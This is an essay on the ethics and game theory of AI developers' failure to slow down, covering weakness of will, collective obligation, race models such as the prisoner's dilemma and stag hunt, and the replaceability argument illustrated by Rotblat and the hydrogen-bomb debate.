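Davidson counts people as weak-willed only if they believe another course is open to them. A developer who sincerely believes that nothing he does could stop a technology therefore isn't weak-willed for failing to stop it. At worst he has a false belief, which is a failure of reasons. This gives anyone who would rather be mistaken than weak a motive for believing that the technology is inevitable. But that belief does little to excuse his own part in the work, since hardly anyone can believe that it is impossible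 to resign.

Richard Holton thinks Davidson's definition misses the usual case. In a 1999 passage that Dodd quotes in *Weakness of will as intention-violation*, Holton described the central cases as those in which people "fail to act on their intentions", and he counted only intentions they should not have revised. By the time a smoker lights up, he has often persuaded himself that one more cigarette will do no harm, so he acts on his judgement at that moment. But he has abandoned the resolution he made that morning, when he knew he would be tempted.

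Suppose a company promises to halt training if a model shows some dangerous ability in a test. The model does, but after a sincere discussion the directors decide that the test was too strict. By Davidson's definition nobody was weak, because the directors did what they thought best. By Holton's, the company was weak-willed if it should have kept its promise, and outsiders can investigate that by asking what prompted the change. New evidence that the test measures the wrong thing would be a good reason, but a rival's product launch would not be if the company made the promise to resist that kind of pressure. States revise resolutions too. The US Congress sets a legal limit on federal borrowing and has repeatedly raised or suspended it as the government approached it, though plenty of economists would say that the mistake was to have the limit.

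Holton later doubted that ordinary people use "weakness of will" as he did. May and Holton's *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012) calls his earlier claim rash, and Stroud and Svirsky's *Notes to Weakness of Will* (2019) also records that he grew less sure of it. Which definition is right hardly matters for judging developers, because both failures often occur together when someone breaks a resolution: the will gives way and the judgement changes to suit.

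It is less clear what weakness could be in a board of directors, which has no cravings of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), analyse a problem about voting that suggests one answer. Imagine three directors who agree that their company should stop if its model is dangerous and its rivals would follow its example, and should otherwise go on. Their opinions are as follows:

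| | Is the model dangerous? | Would rivals follow? | Should the company stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most directors think the model is dangerous, and most think rivals would follow if the company stopped, but most vote to go on. The board as a whole accepts every reason for stopping and doesn't stop, although each director votes as his own beliefs require. Pettit has compared such cases to weakness of will. Encouraging the directors to be more resolute would not help. The company would stop if the board changed its procedure so that directors voted only on whether the model is dangerous and whether rivals would follow, and bound themselves to the conclusion.

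People who know that they are weak-willed may have reason to plan around it. Estlund borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a commission for a book review and write it, but would never write it if he accepted. Many philosophers think that he should therefore decline. Estlund replies that even if they are right, the professor still ought to accept and write. Similarly, if several states would sign a moratorium and then cheat, proposing one might be a mistake, but the states could still have a duty to sign and comply.

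### Threats, honest disagreement and questions nobody asks

Step 4 assumes that anyone who should refrain and doesn't has either misjudged or been weak, but people acting under threat seem to be an exception. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, asks whether the German army could have overthrown Hitler. It had weapons, training and access to him. But informers were everywhere, and a soldier who began recruiting plotters would soon have confided in an informer and been killed. She concludes that the soldiers were unable to do their parts in any sense that matters in practice, and so the army was unable to stage a coup. She grants that a very reckless soldier could have done something. Some officers did try in July 1944, and failed.

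Even a person who is able to refuse may be right not to. Bruno argues in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* that duress can affect whether an act is permissible, not only how much blame the person deserves. If a government threatens a physicist's family, he may judge correctly that he should build what it wants, and doing so shows no weakness of will. Step 4 still holds in this case, because it is no longer true that he should refrain, but the blame moves to whoever made the threat. Commercial pressure is seldom like this. A chief executive who halts a project may lose his job and a good deal of money, but he does not face violence. If a technology is as dangerous as some of its developers believe, it is hard to see how the threat of those losses could make it permissible to continue.

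Someone who rightly judges that building is best also falls outside step 4. In September 2026 President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had asked for two days earlier. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He was giving a reason to build, not confessing to a weak will. If he is right about the race, there is no failure to explain, and if he is wrong, he has misjudged the reasons. Telling him to find the courage to stop would be beside the point in either case.

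The argument does have a gap at step 4, which assumes that developers have reached some judgement, right or wrong. In a large project, each engineer may be responsible for one component and each manager for one deadline, and perhaps nobody asks whether the whole thing should exist. These people have neither judged wrongly nor failed to act on a correct judgement. The simplest fix is to widen "failure of reasons" to include not asking the question when one had good reason to.

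### When nobody is in charge

Companies that want everyone to slow down are a different case. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described one that seemed to have come to agree with its critics but was still in the race. Whether such a company is weak-willed depends on what it is obliged to do if others won't slow down.

Lawford-Smith imagines four furniture removers who drop a piano on a child and can lift it only together. Their firm ought to lift the piano, but no single man can, so each man's share of the duty is conditional. He must take his corner unless he has good evidence that one of the others won't take his. If the others run away, he does nothing wrong by not trying to lift the piano alone, though he should look for help.

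She accepts the awkward consequence that if all four agree beforehand to do nothing, none of them fails in his share, because each has excellent evidence that the rest won't help. All of them still deserve blame for making the agreement. Goodin's *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) sets a stricter condition, arguing that other people's unwillingness excuses only someone who would have done his part if they had done theirs. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, makes a similar case with the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. No guard can kill the emperor alone, or safely ask the others whether they would join in. Aas thinks that the guards who are ready to join an attempt have done all they ought to do, while those who would hang back have not, even if no attempt ever begins.

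A company head who says "we can't stop unless the others do" implies that his company would stop if they did, and outsiders can partly check that. A company ready to stop would say what it needed from its rivals and support rules that bound them all. If the company fights every such rule, it is helping to create the unwillingness to stop that it offers as an excuse.

Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, goes further and argues that people sometimes have a reason to play their part even when the others are unwilling. This is hard to believe in the piano case, but easier where every contribution does some good. Lawford-Smith agrees that if each push eased the weight on the child a little, each man should push whatever the others did. One company's pause might do some good by leaving more time for safety research, or it might achieve nothing, like one man pushing the piano alone.

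The amount that a party can achieve also depends on which party it is. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if people could actually bring it about. In her own paper on the subject, Lawford-Smith argues that a simple yes or no is of little use, because almost anything passes if a tiny chance of success is enough. She prefers to ask how feasible an outcome is, and measures this by the probability of the outcome if an agent takes the best action it has:

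SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here SF is the degree of feasibility, O is the outcome and max A is the best available action. An agent's own reluctance doesn't lower SF, because Lawford-Smith doesn't want to excuse people for failing to try. Other people's reluctance does, because their motives are part of the situation in which the agent acts.

In the earlier example of ten competing teams, one team that quits raises the chance that nobody builds the technology within five years only from 8% to 10%. A government that could ban nine of the teams from building it, and enforce the ban, could raise that chance to 77%. The team and the government might both say "we can't stop this", but the team would have a much better case.

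Nobody can do this calculation for "the AI industry" or "humanity", because neither has a set of actions to choose from. Lawford-Smith excludes crowds that have no way of deciding together, and List and Pettit count a group as an agent only if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them with some consistency. Companies and states usually do this, but a set of rivals with no common procedure does not. Such a set can't literally misjudge its reasons or lack the will to act on them, so its members' failure to stop together may be neither kind of failure.

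This doesn't excuse the members entirely, because people can form a group where none exists. The philosopher Virginia Held argued that even strangers may deserve blame for failing to organise themselves when something urgent needs doing. Lawford-Smith sees a difficulty in this, since no one can organise a group alone, and a group that doesn't exist yet can't have duties. Aas, by contrast, would say that a loose collection of people has a duty if being ready to act would make them likely enough to do it, and he thinks this might be true even of the people of the world. That seems doubtful for humanity as a whole, because most people know so little about one another's intentions. The few leading AI companies are much more like strangers in a stairwell who can see the piano and talk to each other.

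Step 4 therefore has to be about a specific agent. If a person, company or state is able to refrain, in Estlund's sense, and ought to refrain given what others will do and threaten, but carries on, it has misjudged whether to refrain, neglected to ask, or failed to act on its answer. It may well have done more than one of these. When rivals cannot decide together, the technology may get built even if none of them has any of these faults. To stop, they would need an agreement that each could trust the others to keep, which more courage in any one company would not provide.

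## Does competition take the choice away?

Amodei's main reason for thinking the world can't stop building AI is rivalry. Game theory studies situations like this, where each party's outcome depends on what the others do. People who believe nobody can stop an AI race usually call it a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, a purely self-interested developer should keep racing even if it is certain its rivals would slow down.

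### Two games

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the version that the philosopher Derek Parfit uses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the police question you and a partner separately about a joint crime. Each of you can confess or stay silent, and neither will learn the other's choice in time to react. The sentences are as follows, with yours first:

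| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 2 years, 2 years | 12 years, 0 years |
| You confess | 0 years, 12 years | 10 years, 10 years |

Confessing takes two years off your sentence whatever your partner does. The same is true for your partner, so if you both care only about your own sentences, you both confess and serve ten years each, when you could have served two by staying silent. Trust doesn't help, because even if you were sure that your partner would stay silent, you could go free by confessing.

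In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Suppose that half a stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 2:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| You hunt hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now your best choice is to hunt whatever your partner hunts, stag or hare. Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing alone. The stag hunt has two equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which they hunt the stag. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both confess.

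Grace shows how an arms race can change from one game into the other. In each round of her model, building weapons costs a country one unit, and a country that builds alone takes ten units from its rival. Building is better whatever the other country does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each country ten units. On average, a country now loses 1 unit if it builds alone, 10 if it holds back alone, 6 if both build, and nothing if neither does. Each country now does best by matching the other. This is a stag hunt, but one in which cooperation is difficult, because holding back is the better bet only for a country that is more than 80% sure its rival will hold back too.

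### Carlsmith's race

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, took up Grace's argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He imagines that your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If only your country builds it, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance that your country leads the world order. If your rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance that your rival leads. If neither country rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order that follows is between the other two in value.

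If your rival is going to rush, you have a strong case for rushing too, because winning both lowers the risk of extinction and improves the outcome if people survive. If your rival is going slow, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Carlsmith thinks this added risk could easily outweigh the benefit of a better position if people survive. But he doesn't say how much better that position would be, and the type of game depends on it.

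A few added assumptions settle the matter. Let a world order led by your country be worth 1 to you, one led by your rival 0.5, and extinction 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Call the value of the shared order *m*, and suppose that your rival sees the game as a mirror image of how you see it. Your payoffs are then:

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
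| You go slow | 0.9 × *m* | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.35 |

You do better by rushing if your rival rushes, and by going slow if your rival goes slow and 0.9*m* is more than 0.5, that is, if *m* is above about 0.56. You don't know what your rival will do, so let *p* be the probability that it goes slow. Going slow is then worth 0.9*mp* + 0.2(1 − *p*) to you, and rushing is worth 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*). When *m* is above 0.56, going slow is better if *p* is greater than 0.15 ÷ (0.9*m* − 0.35).

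| Value of the shared order (*m*) | Payoff if both go slow | Type of game | Go slow if you think the rival will with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.675 | Stag hunt | above 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | Stag hunt | above 79% |
| 0.55 | 0.495 | Prisoner's dilemma | never |

The extinction risks are the same in all three rows, yet a modest change in how much a country values sharing power is enough to turn a hopeful situation into one that looks hopeless. Your country can go slow in every row, so competition has not taken that choice away. But it gets the payoff for joint slowness only if its rival goes slow too, and whether going slow is wise depends on what it values, how dangerous it thinks the technology is and how much it trusts its rival. The mirror-image assumption also implies that each country thinks it is the safer builder, and they can't both be right.

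The example assumes that only the winner's AI can cause extinction. Carlsmith points out that if your rushing adds to the danger from your rival's rushing, going slow may be best whatever your rival does. Suppose that the two projects fail independently and that either failure kills everyone. If both countries rush, humanity's chance of survival is only 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The order that follows if humanity survives is worth 0.75 to you on average, so your payoff is 0.15. You would do better to go slow, which gives you 0.2. Grace compares such cases to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to do it.

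### How dangerous does it have to be?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives the rule that building against a rival who holds back is worthwhile only if the probability of doom is below *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). Here *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be, both compared with a world in which nobody builds. The limit is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter objected that an ageing leader may see rapid superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever, which would give winning great personal value.

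Losing to the rival, which advocates of racing talk about most, is not part of this rule, but it does affect how much trust a country needs. In the worked example with *m* at 0.75, a country that saw no value in its rival's world order would have to be 59% sure that the rival would hold back, rather than 46%. If the same hostility lowered the value it placed on a shared order to 0.5, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

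Abraham and colleagues also consider how much rushing helps. In their model, being first to build AGI is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and accelerated development by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*. A country that doesn't accelerate still has a chance *x* of finishing first against one that does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game much like the stag hunt if it is smaller. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 25%, *c* has to exceed 2 for the game to be a coordination game. If accelerating barely improves a country's chance of finishing first, a small *c* is enough.

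Real rivals are seldom evenly matched, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a leader and a laggard. It assumes that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. In a winner-takes-all race between level countries, with little doubt about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas imply that both will race unless they think losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to, and above 8.9 each will pause whatever the other does. When one country is well ahead, it can pause and will probably still win, but the laggard may treat the pause as its only chance to overtake.

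None of these models measures what American or Chinese leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates of the danger are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that more people are worried, but we can infer little from it about how a president would weigh a 15% chance of catastrophe against the chance of defeating a rival.

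### Expectations and mistakes

In a stag hunt, a prediction about a rival can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that *m* is 0.75 and that each country thinks the other is 40% likely to go slow. Both rush, confirming each other's suspicions. If both had started at 50%, both would have gone slow, and their expectations would have seemed just as well founded. Expectations could sustain a slowdown, just as they helped sustain Moore's law. Carlsmith therefore warns against assuming that opponents will obviously defect, and suggests that each side signal as credibly as it can that it would do its part.

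A bare promise won't do much, however. Even a country that secretly plans to rush has every reason to sound cooperative, since it gets 0.5 if its rival goes slow and only 0.35 if both rush. The LessWrong post accordingly identifies verification and assurance as the hard part of an agreement. Verification is more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because seeing that the other side has slowed down is itself a reason to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would still prefer to rush, so inspections help only if countries caught rushing are penalized.

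Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" and argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also see why racing is so dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race towards it makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely. This is persuasive for states that accept both claims, but a state can believe in the military advantage and dismiss the danger.

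Carlsmith makes an exception for this kind of player. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control is imaginary will rush whatever anyone else does, and would not even sign an agreement for everyone to slow down. In the worked example, a country that puts the chance of extinction at zero in every case and values a shared order at 0.6 expects 0.75 if both sides rush, so it prefers that to both going slow, which gives it 0.6. Game theorists call this Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this type for each round of a race. Over the whole race, two players who always develop safely earn 59 each, and two who never do earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Developing safely therefore earns more once the chance of disaster is above about 13%, but a player who doesn't believe in the disaster will still expect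 to earn more if neither develops safely.

If the other country knows that its rival will rush, it has to choose between 0.2 and 0.35, so it rushes too, even though it believes that this carries a 55% chance of killing everyone. It has weighed its options correctly. If the danger is real, its rival is the one making the mistake, and evidence that changed the rival's mind would do more good than a draft treaty. In September, President Trump answered the company heads that whoever wins with AI wins. A leader in Deadlock might say that, though so might a leader in a prisoner's dilemma.

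### More teams and more information

So far the choice has been between rushing and going slow. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how cautious teams remain in a race that none of them leaves. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *µ* is high, capability matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

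When *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's poor safety harms it only if it wins. With five evenly matched teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, but edging ahead is as valuable as ever, so each takes more risk. Knowing where teams stand also adds risk, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. Reducing enmity helps a good deal. If *e* falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams that lack this knowledge drops from 60% to 20%.

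Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If *µ* is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take chances and the best of five is rarely weak. The model also leaves out much of what matters here, since the teams choose once, can't respond to one another and don't have the option of stopping. It explains how competition makes teams less cautious, but it isn't evidence that competitors can't stop.

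*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. It responds to Amodei's call for pacing and asks when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government involvement. Each firm can change its speed at any time, and its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Safety research advances steadily, and if the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When this risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. When it is high, the firms can sustain pacing, and racing unconditionally is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, both pacing and unconditional racing are possible equilibria.

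One of their numerical examples lies in the middle range. Two level firms each earn 0.40 in discounted profits if they pace themselves, against about 0.345 if they race for ever. But a leader that slows down alone, lets a rival determined to race catch up and then resumes racing earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had never slowed. Both firms can be kept at the slower pace by the threat that if either speeds up, the other will race from then on.

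Such a threat works only if firms notice cheating. When firms can hide new models before release, one that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. In their model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. An inspection scheme that revealed whether a company was keeping its promises, but not how close its competitors were to overtaking it, would get most of the benefit of sharing information and avoid some of the harm.

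In a true prisoner's dilemma, neither side's choice can influence the other's. Parfit thought that the American and Soviet governments might face one over secret weapons research during the Cold War, but probably not over building and deploying weapons, which each could see the other doing. When a few companies or states deal with each other repeatedly, one's restraint may lead the others to hold back later, so it is no longer clear that racing is in anyone's interest. This effect may weaken as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues note that the game ends once somebody builds AGI, and in their model the threat of future retaliation deters less when each round is more likely to be the last.

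### Is anyone being irrational?

If developers really are in a prisoner's dilemma, they may race into a disaster all of them wanted to avoid. For Parfit, this would not show that they reasoned badly, at least if each has most reason to do what is best for itself, a view he called the Self-interest Theory. He accepted that the theory is "directly collectively self-defeating", which means that when everyone follows it successfully, each person does worse by his own standards than if nobody had. But the theory is about how each person should act, and it doesn't imply that the group will do well if everyone follows it. Each prisoner who confesses does get a shorter sentence than he would have by staying silent. If both stay silent, each gets a shorter sentence than if both had confessed, but he could have got an even shorter one by confessing alone. Parfit called such cases "Each-We Dilemmas".

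On this view, developers can fail to coordinate even though each one responds correctly to its own reasons. Parfit added that if people were choosing a code of conduct to teach in schools, then under the Self-interest Theory they should vote for some version of morality rather than for the theory itself. Likewise, developers who could choose their industry's rules together would have a self-interested reason to choose restraint.

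The defence works only for developers whose aims conflict. Parfit showed that a theory which gives everyone the same aim can't be self-defeating in this way. A developer in Carlsmith's race might care whether humanity survives but not who leads it, and so value every outcome in which humanity survives at 1. Going slow together would then be worth 0.9 to it, rushing alone 0.5, rushing together 0.45 and going slow alone 0.4. It should go slow if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Two such developers could still race if they trusted each other less than that, and neither would have misjudged. Parfit called theories "indeterminate" in cases like this, because people can follow them perfectly and reach either the good outcome or the bad one.

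A company that says it works for the benefit of humanity has claimed a shared aim of this kind, so it can't also argue that its own interests left it no alternative. It can argue that its rival's victory would be worse for everyone, as Amodei does about authoritarian states. That factual claim may be mistaken, and if it is, the failure lies in the company's reasons after all.

Parfit thought that people escape these dilemmas in two ways. They can change themselves, by becoming more trustworthy, more altruistic or less willing to profit from other people's restraint. Or they can change the situation, with a law or a penalty that makes the selfish choice impossible or unattractive. The penalty can sometimes be small. In the worked example with *m* at 0.55, rushing alone beats both going slow by only 0.005, so a fine slightly above that would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and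 a fine above 0.15 would make going slow the better choice whatever the rival did. A government could impose such a fine on companies within its borders, but no authority can impose one on governments. Parfit thought that nations should worry about this as Thomas Hobbes had worried about people living without a state.

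## Is "someone else will build it" a good reason to build?

A developer that has no way to bind its rivals may conclude that its own restraint would be wasted, because someone else would build the technology anyway. This is the replaceability argument, which weapons scientists knew well long before AI companies took it up. It has two premises:

1. If I don't build this technology, someone else will build it about as soon, and the results will be about as bad.
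2. If my refusal would make no difference to the outcome, I do nothing wrong by building.

The first premise is factual and the second is moral. The history of simultaneous invention somewhat supports the first, but only for cases where one inventor drops out and the others continue.

If I accept the factual premise that the technology would arrive just as soon without me, I must also accept that its benefits would, so I can't take credit for them while disclaiming the harm. My remaining reasons to build are private, such as a salary or enjoyment of the work. Many developers actually have a different argument in mind, that they would build more carefully than whoever took their place. That may be a good argument, but it assumes that it matters who builds, which contradicts the factual premise.

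### A chemist and a hundred bandits

Bernard Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*, tested the moral premise on an imaginary chemist called George. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses the job, it will go to another chemist, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

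A utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever has the best consequences overall, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates two complaints in his essay. One is that utilitarians hold George responsible for what the other chemist would do, as if it were George's own act. The other is that George would lose his integrity, by which Williams meant living by one's most important convictions. A utilitarian treats George's opposition to these weapons as one more preference in the total, but George can't think of it that way and still hold it.

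Williams gives George a good reason to refuse, but it isn't clear how much that reason can outweigh. If George could delay a plague weapon for ten years by taking the job and working slowly, the people who would otherwise die might think his integrity a poor reason to refuse it. Williams allowed for this in the same essay, where he imagined Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth himself. He thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot.

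Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most people are reluctant to take the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" seriously, but that it is very hard to fault, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He grouped it with other arguments about how little a single act matters, including the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to count. He attacked that excuse with a story, retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first week, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. In the second, each takes one bean from every bowl. Because nobody can notice the loss of one bean, each bandit goes home believing he has harmed no one, but the villagers are just as hungry as the week before.

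Glover answered that harms too small to notice still add up. A bandit who causes a hundredth of the hunger in a hundred people has done as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch. This "principle of divisibility" is a good reply to an engineer who says he wrote only one component of a weapon. But it doesn't answer George's colleague, because if a bandit stays at home and a substitute takes his hundred beans, the villagers go just as hungry.

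Derek Parfit, who adapted the bandits example, held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference on its own. This explains why a hired killer can't defend himself by saying that a colleague would have taken the contract. But we can use this principle only to decide who shares the blame, and George may also want to know whether refusing would help anyone.

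Some critics of Glover appeal to fairness instead. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019*, Glover distinguished someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, from someone who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. The critics reply that failing to do one's part is unfair even when it doesn't burden the others. A developer that keeps building while most others hold back exploits their restraint, however little it adds to the danger. But fairness gives the first developer little reason to stop, because no others are holding back yet.

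The notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* raise a further worry that people who accepted this sort of reasoning would use bad versions of it to excuse terrible behaviour. One solution Glover considered was to keep the idea secret from most people, which is no longer possible in any industry where executives use the argument in public.

### How much does one exit delay?

Refusing to build a technology that someone else would build often makes a small difference, or has a small chance of making a large one, even when people say it makes none. Kagan (2011) discussed acts that do harm only if enough people perform them. Suppose that a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds, so on average each purchase leads to one more chicken. An engineer's resignation could work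 the same way. It will probably delay nothing, but if there is a one in 50 chance that it sets the project back a year, the expected delay is about a week.

If several developers quit entirely, the combined delay can be longer than the sum of the delays each would cause by quitting alone. Suppose 12 equally capable developers are working on a technology independently. Each would take 12 years on average by itself, and its chance of success is the same every month however long it has been trying. When a developer quits, its staff and money leave the field and the others carry on as before. The average wait until the first success is then 12 years divided by the number of developers still working.

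| Developers that quit | Developers left | Average wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 year | none |
| 1 | 11 | 1.09 years | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 7 | 1.71 years | 37 weeks |
| 10 | 2 | 6 years | 5 years |

A developer that quits alone delays the technology by about five weeks. If ten quit together, the delay is five years, far more than ten times as long, because each departure removes a larger share of the developers still working. The tenth departure alone accounts for two of those years.

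The assumption about staff and money is the most likely to fail. If 80% of each quitter's capacity moved to the remaining developers, one exit would delay the technology by about six days and ten exits by about ten weeks. Resignations that only move engineers between companies therefore achieve very little. A law that stops the work, or an agreement that also covers hiring and investment, would produce delays much closer to those in the table.

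### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he wanted a deterrent in case Hitler got one first. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at dinner that its real aim was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat's reason for joining was gone. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

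The premise that someone else would build the bomb was true in Rotblat's case. His colleagues tested one the following July, and there is no sign that his departure delayed them. But the premise was false for the United States in its supposed race with Germany. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" of what Hitler was trying to do had spurred President Roosevelt to build the bomb. The fear was reasonable at first, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission. But a developer who builds because of a rival needs to keep checking what the rival is doing, and hardly anyone at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, changed course when Germany no longer seemed likely to build a bomb.

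Rotblat asked the others why they had stayed, both at the time and much later. They most often cited scientific curiosity. Rotblat recalled that these colleagues wanted to find out whether their predictions were right, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said they felt they had gone too far not to see how the calculations came out. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought all of these people were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

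Nobody on this list argued that someone else would have done the job. Rotblat was describing other people's motives forty years later, and because he had left, he may not have been the fairest judge of those who stayed. But he also admitted that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

If he was right about his colleagues, the project went on for several reasons. The scientists who thought it should stop but stayed to protect their careers showed a failure of will. The majority, who left the question to others, showed a failure of reasons, at least if that includes not asking a question one ought to ask. So did the curious ones, who put off the question until the answer could no longer affect whether the bomb existed. Those who were thinking of the war with Japan acted on a judgement, and people still argue about whether it was correct.

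When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, and the security chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A large group of physicists might have slowed the project by leaving together, but Rotblat, the only one ready to go, couldn't ask the others to join him.

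### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In response, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the physicist Edward Teller and others pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It would get most of its energy from fusing light nuclei, and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the existing bombs. Teller evidently saw little value in delaying it by a few years. In a 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi, quoted in *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), he had written that if the bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, and that "all that we can do is to retard its completion by some years".

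The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October under Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort. The eight members present thought the Super had a better than even chance of working within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. They disagreed about what the United States should promise.

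Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They thought that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers to mankind far outweighed any military advantage. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example. They answered fears of a Soviet Super by arguing that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. This argument works even if a rival will build the weapon, because it rejects the idea that a rival's having a weapon is a reason to have it oneself.

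The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted renunciation to depend on other countries. They proposed that the president invite all nations to pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test from a distance, so the pledge would have some value even without inspectors.

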